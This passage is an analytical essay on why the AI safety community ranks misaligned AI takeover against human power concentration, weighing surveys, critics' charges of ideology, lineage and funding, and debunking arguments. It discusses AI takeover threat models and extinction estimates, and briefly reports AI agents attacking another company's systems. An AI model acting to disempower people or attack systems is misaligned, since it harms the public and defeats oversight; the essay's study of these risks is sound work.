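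Hutchinson listed the change in OpenAI's board among the mere causes. OpenAI and DeepMind had presented themselves as wanting to keep the world safe, and events like the board's replacement made it vivid that some of the main players were after power. She noted that this could alarm people even if it was no worse than they should have expected. Whether the crisis was evidence therefore depends on what someone believed beforehand. Someone who had always expected the board to lose such a fight learned very little from its defeat, unlike someone who had given it an even chance of winning.

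Another possible cause is that, as more people worry about AI, more of the community's allies have no special interest in the distant future, and many of these allies find power concentration more plausible than extinction. Hutchinson thought this gave people an incentive, perhaps an unconscious one, to emphasise power concentration. Davidson raised a similar consideration openly when he announced the coups report. He wrote that if the fear of misaligned AI doesn't persuade the world to slow down, the fear of coups might be more convincing and achieve many of the same goals. So someone could talk about coups much more often while still worrying just as much about misaligned takeover.

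Hutchinson decided to give dangers short of extinction somewhat more priority than she used to. She worried that she was partly deferring to the "general zeitgeist" without fully understanding the reasons for it, and she wasn't sure that power concentration and AI takeover were even roughly equal. Her main doubt was whether concentrated power would last, since most things people do stop mattering within a few centuries, often within a few years, whereas extinction is forever. AI might let a dictator live indefinitely, which would remove one of the usual ways dictatorships end. But AI would also produce a lot of new technology, which has often upset the balance of power.

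### MacAskill's reply

MacAskill answered that Hutchinson was wrong to connect AI takeover so closely with extinction. He expected humans to survive in most cases where AI disempowers them. Current civilisation uses about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, so AI systems could keep some humans alive with a tiny share of what is available. Only a few of the systems would need to care slightly about doing so, whether from nostalgia, past promises or a wish to study people. He also thought AI would almost certainly go on to settle other stars, whether or not humans survived.

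One reader objected that quite compelling arguments suggest extinction is the most likely result of disempowerment. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has guessed that a takeover would have about a 25 percent chance of causing human extinction within 300 years, though he expected about half of the people alive at the time to die. MacAskill's position doesn't depend on takeover being harmless. He argued that work on AI safety, like work on power concentration, is mostly about who will guide the future.

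If he is right, Hutchinson's argument from permanence gives much less reason to prioritize takeover over dictatorship, because a human ruler with loyal AI might last as long as an AI that rules for itself. The comparison then depends on how likely each outcome is and how badly each ruler would govern. Priorities could also change without new evidence about AI. Someone who ranks dangers by the chance of extinction will give dictatorship almost no weight, however likely she thinks it is, but she will rank it higher if she decides that a permanent dictatorship would also ruin the future. Hutchinson thought she might have focused too much on extinction in the past.

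MacAskill also saw the turn as partly a correction, because much more effort goes into AI safety than into power concentration.

### How far the community has moved

The shift toward work on human power concentration has barely begun. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on the risk, and a researcher appealing for more help in 2026 put the number working full time at perhaps a dozen. Funding may grow faster. In response to Hadshar's profile, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving wrote that the risk seemed at least as great as that of AI takeover. The grantmaker hoped that ten times as many people would be doing useful work on it by 2027, and invited people to apply for funding to change careers.

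The grantmaker's comment is about the size of the risk, but most of the other reasons people gave were at least partly about neglectedness. One respondent to the February survey thought every danger on the list deserved much more support, so answered mainly by which seemed most neglected. Another wanted less effort on bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it, and more on authoritarian rule because those agencies might help bring it about. Davidson's August 2025 ranking fits the same pattern, since it put takeover first in importance but coups first for what the next person should work on.

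Neglectedness can't explain everything in the survey, though. Respondents who expected AI to be able to do more than 90 percent of today's jobs by 2032 leaned toward more work on misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later wanted substantially less. Alignment was equally crowded for both groups, so they must have disagreed about something else, most likely whether researchers would solve alignment in time. This is some evidence that beliefs about the danger affect priorities, although the survey didn't measure those beliefs directly.

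The turn also owes a lot to a few well-connected people. Hadshar co-wrote the coups report and then the 80,000 Hours profile. MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, ran the smaller survey and set up Forethought, where Davidson and Hadshar work. One critic of the larger survey complained that its organisers had invited people with similar views, given them memos by prominent members of the community about human takeover, and then reported that leaders agreed. He thought the invitees represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking on the subject. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were most visible, and that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading any.

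Even if the organiser is right, admired people did move first, and a field that copies its leaders would be expected to change only when they do. The strict version of path dependence, in which the founders' priorities hardly change, looks wrong. A looser version is still possible, because Forethought may have become a new founder whose interests others adopt. Views from people less close to Forethought would help to settle this. Another commenter listed several such groups, including academic machine learning researchers, MIRI and the campaigners who want to pause AI development. An attendee thought about half of these groups had been decently represented.

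None of this shows that people now assign takeover a smaller share of the risk. The 2020 survey had no separate category for power concentration, and the 2026 surveys didn't ask people to divide the risk among scenarios. The clearest change is in where leaders want the next person to work, as we'd expect if neglectedness mattered most. In that case, enthusiasm for work on power concentration should fade as the field grows. If several hundred people come to work on it full time and its advocates still recommend it because hardly anyone does, they will be repeating an old argument that no longer holds.

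## The charge of ideology and lineage

The explanations so far come mostly from members of the AI safety community or people who sympathise with it. Outside critics offer less flattering explanations, often several at once. A typical critic argues that the fear of AI takeover descends from eugenics, that longtermist philosophers made it respectable, and that tech billionaires fund it.

That sentence makes three separate charges. The *lineage* charge is that concern about takeover descends from transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings with technology, and through it from eugenics. The *ideology* charge is that longtermist values lead people to single out takeover. The *interest* charge is that funders and companies gain from talk of powerful AI. Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, a researcher who has never heard of transhumanism might overrate the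 risk of takeover because her salary depends on it.

### Seven movements and eugenics

The main source for the lineage charge is a 2024 paper in the online journal First Monday by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist. Gebru and Torres wanted to explain why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any task. They read the writings of leading figures, news investigations of who funds whom, and histories of eugenics. Their answer was a bundle of seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critical essay in the magazine Asterisk, describes them roughly like this:

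| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to gain longer lives and new abilities |
| Extropianism | People should settle space and create many kinds of posthuman minds |
| Singularitarianism | Humans will build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon |
| Cosmism | Nearly the same as extropianism |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide better (Yudkowsky founded this community) |
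| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | Effects on the distant future are among the most important things in ethics |

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) divides the historical case into two waves of eugenics. First-wave eugenicists, following the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, wanted to improve the "human stock" by getting some people to have more children and stopping others from having any. The second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to enhance people within a single generation. The biologist Julian Huxley connects the two waves. According to Globaia's guide to the movements, he developed transhumanism and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

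Gebru and Torres also argue that the old attitudes survived. They point to the fascination with IQ among the bundle's members and to the members' support for Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence. They see a religious pattern too, in which AGI brings either paradise or the apocalypse. They list billionaires, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Sam Altman, who hold some of these views and have together put tens of billions of dollars into the movements.

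Gebru and Torres offer all of this as an argument against trying to build AGI. They say nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody has specified what it is for. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, adds that the movement to build AGI centralises power and uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

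### From a family tree to a division of risk

Gebru and Torres don't ask whether a misaligned takeover is more likely than a coup or an engineered pandemic. A critic who uses their history to explain how the AI safety community weighs these risks would have to add three claims: that people got their worry about takeover from this tradition, that the tradition raised their estimates of the danger and not just their interest in it, and that it raised those estimates more for takeover than for other catastrophes.

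The first claim is partly right, since many people met the argument through Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who both wrote as transhumanists. But the worry is older than the transhumanist movement. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Peter Singer, the philosopher who inspired effective altruism, points to Turing's early warning, which came in 1951, six years before the Huxley essay that Gebru and Torres quote.

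The third claim has the least support. The history of eugenics is largely about governments deciding who could have children, so someone who learned from it would have more reason to fear human rulers with powerful tools than to fear misaligned AI. Gebru and Torres raise a similar worry when they say that the race to AGI centralises power.

*Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro (2026), comes closer to supplying the missing steps. It argues that the tradition determined what counts as a safety problem. Silva and Oduro think it's not a coincidence that people who call themselves AI safety researchers treat catastrophic misuse and loss of control as safety risks but leave racism to a separate field called AI ethics.

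They tested this on 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, using language models to classify them from their titles and abstracts. Safety research grew from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of accepted papers. Only 11 percent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, and none made it their main subject.

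Some of that contrast comes from the definitions. Silva and Oduro told the models to put each paper in only one category. They defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, and safety as research on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. A paper mainly about racial discrimination would therefore count as ethics even if its writers considered it safety research. This problem doesn't affect the growth figures or the finding that only three of the 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in safety terms.

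Even without that problem, the study couldn't show whether the tradition gives more weight to AI that escapes control than to terrorists with AI-designed weapons, because its safety category includes both. It is much better evidence that safety researchers neglect discrimination than that they overrate takeover.

### Brennan's reply

Brennan mainly objects that the bundle groups people who disagree about almost everything that matters here. Yudkowsky thinks AGI built with current knowledge would wipe out humanity, and wants to stop AI research indefinitely. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history, and that those who delay it will be responsible for the deaths of sick and starving people. Gebru and Torres put both men in the bundle. Andreessen doesn't seem to have minded, since *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*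 (Torres, 2023) reports that his Twitter profile once described him as a "TESCREAList".

Brennan accepts that the label describes a real set of shared assumptions. Yudkowsky and Andreessen agree that human minds aren't special, that the future will get very strange very soon, and that AI will do a lot to determine it. An outsider might miss this agreement. But Brennan thinks Torres too often treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held all of them. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

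Torres answers part of this in an article linked from DAIR's page. It contrasts effective altruists with "effective accelerationists", who want to develop AI as fast as possible, and concludes that the two groups have more or less the same vision of the future. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone who works on AGI accepts these worldviews, but they claim that the ideologies drive the race anyway.

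That answer works for a critique of AGI but doesn't help with risk estimates, because Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about the odds of takeover. Gebru and Torres also name Vitalik Buterin. If one tradition can produce Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster, Buterin's 12 percent and Andreessen's cheerful dismissal, then membership in it can't explain why someone's estimate is high. Membership may explain why all three men thought about superhuman AI at all, when most people of their generation didn't.

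### Longtermist values and the culture of the field

The ideology charge is about the values people hold now, wherever those values came from. According to Singer, some effective altruists made the longtermist argument that losing all future human generations would be so much worse than any short-term problem that preventing that loss should come first.

Whether people count future lives can change which problem they prioritize, even when they agree on the probabilities. Suppose two people agree that takeover has a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and that a different problem is certain to kill 100 million. One counts only people alive today, so for her takeover means 80 million expected deaths, and she works on the other problem. The other is a longtermist, who also counts the 80 trillion future lives that takeover would prevent in this example. For him the expected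 loss is about 800 billion lives, 8,000 times the loss from the other problem.

Longtermism can therefore explain why someone ranks takeover above discrimination, unemployment or an ordinary epidemic, but it does much less to explain why they would rank takeover above a permanent dictatorship, which could also ruin the whole future.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of the community's beliefs and habits. It examines how the community sustains itself, focusing on four areas where members produce and spread ideas: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, calls the study an ethnography, a study in which researchers observe a group's everyday practices.

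Ahmed and colleagues illustrate how the parts connect with an imaginary computer science student who wants to do good. She joins a student group that reads *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums, and chooses a career reducing the risks from AI. She ends up at a company building large language models, and in her spare time she reads safety papers posted on the same forums. She never has to leave the community to find books, a job or evidence.

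Ahmed and colleagues concluded that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They wrote that its culture "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* also cites the study for the point that members rely heavily on trust and reputation. Some of the insiders McLean interviewed complained about this too.

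This is good evidence about how beliefs spread, but it doesn't test whether the members' values distort those beliefs. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study rival communities such as AI ethics in depth, so their work can't show whether the safety community mixes morals and facts more than others do. Cancer researchers also share a moral conviction, meet at the same conferences and compete for the same prizes. Ahmed and colleagues also didn't ask how people divide the risk between takeover and other catastrophes.

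### Whether values stay out of the probabilities

Defenders reply that values affect how bad an outcome is, not how likely it is. Brennan makes a version of this point about climate change, which the longtermist philosopher Toby Ord gives a one in a thousand chance of causing human extinction. Brennan argues that someone who cared only about the present might respond by doing a bit more about it, while a longtermist should seriously consider banning aeroplanes for a while. Longtermists aren't campaigning for a ban, because they think other threats are more likely to cause extinction. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is "about factual matters".

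Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, partly agree. They trace many disputes between AI ethics and AI safety to different views of how likely AI is to get out of control. The safety side generally expects that people will eventually be able to build systems they can't control, while the ethics side considers this negligibly likely or even impossible in the foreseeable future. The paper lists values as a separate difference. The safety side tends to want to help as many people as possible, including future generations, while the ethics side gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens.

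The two questions are therefore separate in principle, but in practice values affect the estimates through the definition of a catastrophe. In a 2002 essay, Bostrom defined existential risks to include anything that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life from Earth. People can't estimate the probability of such a loss until they have decided what that potential is. Dejan Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, objects that Bostrom's definition puts a fair and sustainable world that never develops advanced technology in the same category as a nuclear holocaust.

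Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance to AI takeover, 5 percent to a world dictatorship that falls after a thousand years, and 15 percent to a comfortable society that never leaves Earth. A longtermist who wants humanity to settle the stars might count takeover and the comfortable society as existential catastrophes, so takeover would make up 40 percent of the total existential risk. Someone who cares about freedom but not space might instead count takeover and the dictatorship, so takeover would make up 67 percent. The longtermist gives takeover a smaller share of the risk, even though both accept the same forecasts.

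The same problem affects published figures. Carlsmith gives 95 percent to his last claim, that losing power permanently would be an existential catastrophe, but that number is largely a judgement about value. Aschenbrenner wanted to halve the chance of catastrophe because an AI in power might have good values, which didn't change any prediction about who would end up in control.

People mix the questions more freely in everyday speech. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. When an interviewer asked him about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". That would be true whether the chance of extinction was 50 percent or 0.001 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called superhuman AI "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".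 He could have meant the size of the harm, its likelihood or both.

The differences Bristow and colleagues describe also go together, which is suspicious. If values did not influence probability estimates, people who care about future generations would have no obvious reason to also think rogue AI is likely. Values might influence what people are willing to believe, but the influence could run the other way, since someone who becomes convinced that AI may soon end the human race has a new reason to think about future generations. A survey could reduce the confusion by asking separately about values and about the likelihood of specific events, such as AI systems commanding most of the world's armed forces against their governments' wishes.

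### Following the money

Different critics have made the charge of self-interest over time. *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, a March 2024 opinion article in The Daily Beast, made an early version of it. It pointed out that the RAND Corporation, a think tank that helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI, had taken $25 million from Open Philanthropy. It also said that Christiano, then joining a government AI safety institute, saw the odds of AI eradicating humanity as a coin flip. But the 46 percent estimate he had published the year before included many futures in which humanity survives.

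By late 2025, White House advisers were making the charge. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg). (Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests.) Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In October, Fortune (2025) reported that Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, described effective altruists and the AI safety lobby as traditional allies of the left who were angry about losing influence.

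In November 2025 Sacks extended the charge to donors. He blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which Fortune (2025) summarised as an alleged $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires. He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She traces much of their money to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Coefficient Giving.

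The charge became more prominent in 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems in July and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Yáñez-Richards (2026) reports in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* that a White House memo attacked effective altruism as "globalist" and sectarian. In *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, DataRepublican writes that online investigators who traced the funding behind calls for a slowdown repeatedly found effective altruists.

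The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* gives one of the most detailed versions of the charge. It concerns an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which 1,300 employees of American AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits helped organise the letter. One of the people who run them has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016, and later worked for a charity that had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's fund. Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire, later went to prison for fraud.

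These links are evidence that the people involved are closely connected, but they can't show that money changed anyone's beliefs. The investigators started with people who wanted a slowdown and looked for shared donors. They didn't run the same search on a comparison group, such as people who want AI to go faster. Many of those people would presumably have venture capital in common. And the 1,300 people who signed the letter earn their living from companies that a slowdown could hurt.

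Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP for *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that much more of the movement's money has gone to global health than to AI for many years. That answers the claim that the whole movement is a front for AI regulation, but it doesn't address whether a few donors dominate AI safety.

*A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 analysis of the field's funding and research, supports both sides on that question. It reports that the field once depended on a single donor, as the critics say, but that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 and about $268 million of venture capital has gone into safety startups. It also found that funding and research rarely coincide. Interpretability gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. If donors were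 paying for particular conclusions, we'd expect research to follow grants more closely. However, AI companies fund a lot of interpretability research themselves, and the salaries they pay don't count as grants.

Academic critics make a version of the interest charge with the opposite politics. Sacks thinks fear of AI leads to too much regulation, whereas Gebru and Torres think it lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while avoiding responsibility for unsafe products. Sacks's side has interests and an ideology of its own. He was one of the lead architects of the Trump administration's AI plan. In *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, Smith (2026) argues that the plan treats AI progress as inevitable and reads like a growth strategy for the industry.

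### What companies gain from each danger

Bristow and colleagues list several ways talk of existential risk helps technology companies. It makes their products sound powerful, which attracts investors and staff. It may lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. It also draws attention away from copyright, surveillance and low pay.

But it can also hurt them badly, because a company that says its product may kill everyone invites lawsuits, strict laws and perhaps a ban. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial in the Hindustan Times, notes that OpenAI scrapped plans to release its latest model in September 2026 after it appeared too dangerous in testing. A company that used fear only to sell its products would have released the model.

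In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives another reason to doubt that the warnings are marketing. He says AI companies discourage their staff from talking about existential risk, so most people who give interviews about it have already left. This counts against the simplest version of the charge, but a more careful version could survive it. A chief executive might want to warn the public in his own words and present his company as the solution, while keeping blunter employees quiet.

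None of these commentators asks which catastrophe a company would prefer people to fear. The incentives seem to differ:

| Danger | What a company gains by stressing it | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | Its products sound powerful, and new rules may burden rivals | Customers and lawmakers may see the product as defective |
| Misuse | It has a reason to keep its models closed and watch its users | Courts may blame it for what users do |
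| Power concentration | Very little, unless the suspected plotters are foreign | Its own leaders become suspects |

If self-interest shaped the estimates that companies publish, we would expect companies to say most about misuse, somewhat less about takeover, and least about power concentration. Anthropic is a partial exception, since Claude's constitution names the company's own staff among the people who might seize power. Fortune (2026) reported the investor Gavin Baker's claim that people he trusts heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". This account is second-hand, and Baker gave it on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. But a company that expected such a future would have good reason to prefer a public debate about misaligned AI to one about powerful companies.

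## When a belief's origin counts against it

Even if the critics are right that today's researchers got their fear of AI takeover from transhumanists with rich friends, the fear could still be accurate. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the *genetic fallacy*. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are not a reliable way to learn chemistry, but he was right that benzene is a ring.

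Chemists can ignore the dream because they have since tested the structure in other ways. A belief's origin matters more when nothing else supports the belief. If a woman takes an umbrella because her neighbour forecast rain, and then learns that he chooses his forecasts by rolling a die, she has lost her reason for carrying the umbrella, though it may still rain.

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, distinguishes a belief's causes from its grounds. He believes his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory helps cause the belief and is also a good reason for it. A strong wish for Tom to have a son could cause the same belief without being a reason for it.

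### Cohen's worry about Oxford

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. The distinction is between sentences that are true by their meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and sentences whose truth also depends on the world. Both groups knew the same arguments. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) recounts that Cohen found this disturbing, because studying at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

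In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, Cohen compared his own strongly political upbringing to a religious one. Both produce intense belief in things that most people consider obviously false, and both give believers a shared feeling of being embattled. According to Boot, in a paper also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, Cohen questioned whether such beliefs are rational, not whether they are true. A reviewer in New Left Review found the charge of irrationality "rather strained", since few people consider their beliefs irrational just because a case they haven't heard might be equally strong. But Cohen had heard Harvard's case and still suspected he would have accepted it if he had studied there.

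It seems natural to conclude that he should become less confident. Schechter sets out the reasoning: if an irrelevant factor helped cause a belief, the belief doesn't reflect the evidence alone, so people shouldn't hold it as strongly. Elga (2008) disagrees in *Lucky to be rational*. He thinks people should become less confident only if the factor put them at risk of breaking their own standards of reasoning.

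Elga imagines a pilot who works out that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying high enough to be short of oxygen. Lack of oxygen can ruin judgment while leaving a person relaxed and confident. The pilot should therefore trust her calculation much less, even if she did it perfectly. Cohen would be in her position if Oxford students gave local experts more credit than their own standards allow.

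But Elga thinks Cohen could keep his belief if each university taught different standards and its students applied them without error. At least one university would then have bad standards, which is unsettling, but nobody can prove their own standards right without relying on some of them. If people needed such proof to keep a belief, they would have to give up nearly everything they believe.

Vavova instead proposes that people should lower their confidence to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken. In her example, a woman watches a short video in a laboratory, then reads data on whether pets help chronically ill old people. She thinks the data overwhelmingly show that they do, and buys her grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then email her that half the videos contained hidden cues that made viewers misread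 the data. She can't reason that since pets do help, she must have seen a video without the cues, because that relies on the belief in question. The experimenters could also have seen such cues without knowing it, but they have no evidence that they did, so they needn't worry.

By this test, Cohen should probably worry. He thought Harvard was as good as Oxford at training philosophers, yet one of them was apparently misleading its students, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. Vavova adds that he could have kept his belief if he had learned that Harvard's leading philosopher was extremely charismatic and Oxford's was boring, since Harvard students would then have been more likely to be swayed by charisma.

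The best-known argument of this kind in philosophy is about morality. In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), Sharon Street pointed out that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not it is objectively true that they should. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone values, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led people to them. Street concluded that moral truths depend on what people value, so her argument lets people keep their ordinary moral beliefs. People who worry about AI takeover can't defend their belief in the same way, because whether machines seize power doesn't depend on anyone's values in the way Street thinks morality does.

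### The argument against the weight on takeover

A *debunking argument* holds that a belief loses support because what caused it had no connection with its truth. Applied to the AI safety community's estimates, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some factor X caused members of the community to assign takeover a large share of the risk.
2. X would have had this effect whether or not takeover was the likeliest danger.
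3. The members have no support for the weighting that is independent of X.
4. So they should be less confident in it.

Origins that might count against the community's belief about takeover include founding texts that assumed a fast takeoff, a habit of confusing neglectedness with probability, and the selection of people who already feared takeover. This argument applies only to estimates of takeover's probability, not to people's choices about where to work. Nobody has measured how much any of these factors changed the estimates.

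X must also have affected estimates of takeover more than estimates of other dangers. If X had doubled Christiano's 2023 figure for takeover and left his other figures unchanged, correcting it would reduce takeover's share from 48 percent (22 points of 46) to 31 percent (11 of 35). If X had doubled all his figures, as general pessimism might, correcting them would halve the total but leave takeover's share at 48 percent.

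Whether the second premise is true depends on how X works. Someone who reads *Superintelligence* and finds it convincing has formed her belief partly by checking its reasoning, and she might have rejected a worse argument. Someone who copies her mentor would have copied him whatever he thought. But his view may itself have been a response to evidence, and if it is accurate, so is her copy of it. So a debunker who relies on copying has to show that the founders would have feared takeover whatever the evidence.

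That is hard to show. The founders had no capable general-purpose systems to experiment on, but they changed their minds in response to arguments. Yudkowsky set out in 2000 to build a superintelligence as soon as possible and only later decided that one would be dangerous by default, so his fear didn't simply come from a lifelong dread of machines.

The premise holds up much better for self-selection. Suppose people in the earlier invented population, whose honest estimates follow a bell curve in log-odds, join the field only if they put the risk above 20 percent. This table shows what happens when better or worse evidence shifts the centre of the whole population's estimates.

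| Centre of the population's estimates | Share of the population that joins | Members' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 28% |
| 10% | 21% | 31% |
| 20% | 50% | 36% |

When evidence raises the population's typical estimate from 5 to 20 percent, the members' average rises by only eight points, so an outsider learns little from how worried the members are. She would learn more from the fraction of people looking into the question who became worried enough to join, which rises eightfold.

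The third premise depends on evidence about AI itself, but Vavova's test restricts what can count as independent support. A researcher who learned about instrumental convergence from *Superintelligence* can't reassure herself by rereading the book and finding it convincing again. An experiment whose result could have counted against the theory would help, particularly if people who had never read the book interpreted it. So would asking someone who dislikes the conclusion to look for errors in the argument. Just as chemists didn't have to give up the benzene ring because of its origin, she needn't give up an argument forever because she first met it in a suspect setting.

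Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't specify how much less confident people should be. Vavova says only that they should revise "accordingly", and admits that people sometimes can't correct for an influence because they don't know how it affected them. In other cases, the evidence of bad influence is too weak to justify dropping the belief. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these "gray cases" and argues they can still give someone a practical reason to act on the worry. For an AI safety researcher, that might mean spending a month on the best work by people who think her field is mistaken.

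### What agreement is worth

Probability theory makes the argument more exact. Let C be the claim that takeover is likelier than every other AI catastrophe combined, and let A be the fact that the AI safety community agrees with C. By Bayes' theorem, an outsider who learns of the agreement should believe C with probability

P(C | A) = P(A | C) × P(C) ÷ [P(A | C) × P(C) + P(A | not C) × P(not C)].

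P(C) is her initial estimate of the chance that C is true, P(A | C) is the chance that the community would agree with C if C is true, and P(A | not C) is the chance that it would agree if C is false. Suppose she starts at 10 percent. That figure and the others in this table are invented.

| Chance of agreement if C is true | Chance of agreement if C is false | Her estimate after learning of it |
|---|---|---|
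| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% |

In the first row, the community would be equally likely to hold the view whether or not it is true, so its agreement is no evidence. In the second, the probability that the view is true, given the community's agreement, is (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6), or about 14 percent. A successful debunking argument would move the outsider from the third row to one of the others.

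The number of people who agree matters only to the extent that they judged independently. In the second row, agreement is 1.5 times as likely if C is true as if it is false. If ten people each independently gave her evidence of that strength, her estimate would rise from 10 percent to more than 85 percent, but it would rise to only 14 percent if nine of them had copied the tenth.

The length of time someone has held a view also adds little evidence for it. Garfinkel has argued that the longer and more publicly people hold a view, the harder they find it to change their minds. Learning that a respected person argued for something 15 years ago and still believes it is therefore only slightly better evidence than learning that they once argued for it. He suggested giving extra weight to junior academics in long-running debates. When a commenter objected that young engineers fall for fashions,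 he guessed that the most reliable people have studied a subject for at least a few years but less than a couple of decades. In AI safety, that would mean giving less weight to the views of both the founders and this year's students.

All of this is reason to discount the community's testimony, but it doesn't weaken the arguments themselves. Suppose the outsider gives the community's agreement no weight, then reads its arguments and judges that they are four times as likely to look this good if C is true as if it is false. Her odds on C rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31 percent.

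Members of the community can't separate the two so easily. A researcher may say that she doesn't rely on her colleagues because she has examined the arguments herself. But if X affected how she examined them, she is like the pilot checking her own sums at high altitude. If she would probably have found the arguments convincing whether or not they were good, her conviction is no better evidence than her colleagues' agreement. The arguments may still be sound, so she has reason to get a second opinion, preferably from someone X didn't affect.

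### Dangers that are hard to analyse

Garfinkel suggested that people stay worried about dangers they can't study well. If this explains the community's concern, it would make the concern look accidental, but wouldn't make it unreasonable. Garfinkel was thinking of the ranking of risks in *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord himself called the case for AI risk the most speculative case for any major risk in the book.

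Garfinkel estimates that someone who puts the risk at 10 percent has about a 90 percent chance of becoming less worried if she ever sees the matter clearly. Suppose she has a 90 percent chance of lowering her estimate to 1 percent and a 10 percent chance of raising it to 91 percent. The average of those outcomes, weighted by probability, is still 10 percent, so she has no reason to lower her estimate in advance.

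Suppose there are ten such dangers and researchers can analyse only five. On average, four or five of those will fall to 1 percent. The other five will stay at 10 percent and rank above nearly all the analysed ones, even though each would have had a nine in ten chance of falling too if researchers could have studied it. The ranking then depends mostly on what researchers can study.

Garfinkel thought this might be most of the reason the community is so worried about misaligned AI, but he still considered the worry rational. A danger with a 10 percent chance of happening deserves more concern than one with a 1 percent chance, even if the person worrying about it expects her efforts to "look a bit misguided after the fact".

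The difficulty of analyzing the danger is a problem for the debunking argument. It seems to satisfy the second premise, since people who can't find out whether the danger is real would stay worried either way, yet it doesn't require them to lower their estimates. The difficulty kept them from getting evidence that might have changed the 10 percent estimate, but it didn't raise that estimate. Debunking works when a cause has pushed an estimate away from where it would otherwise have been.

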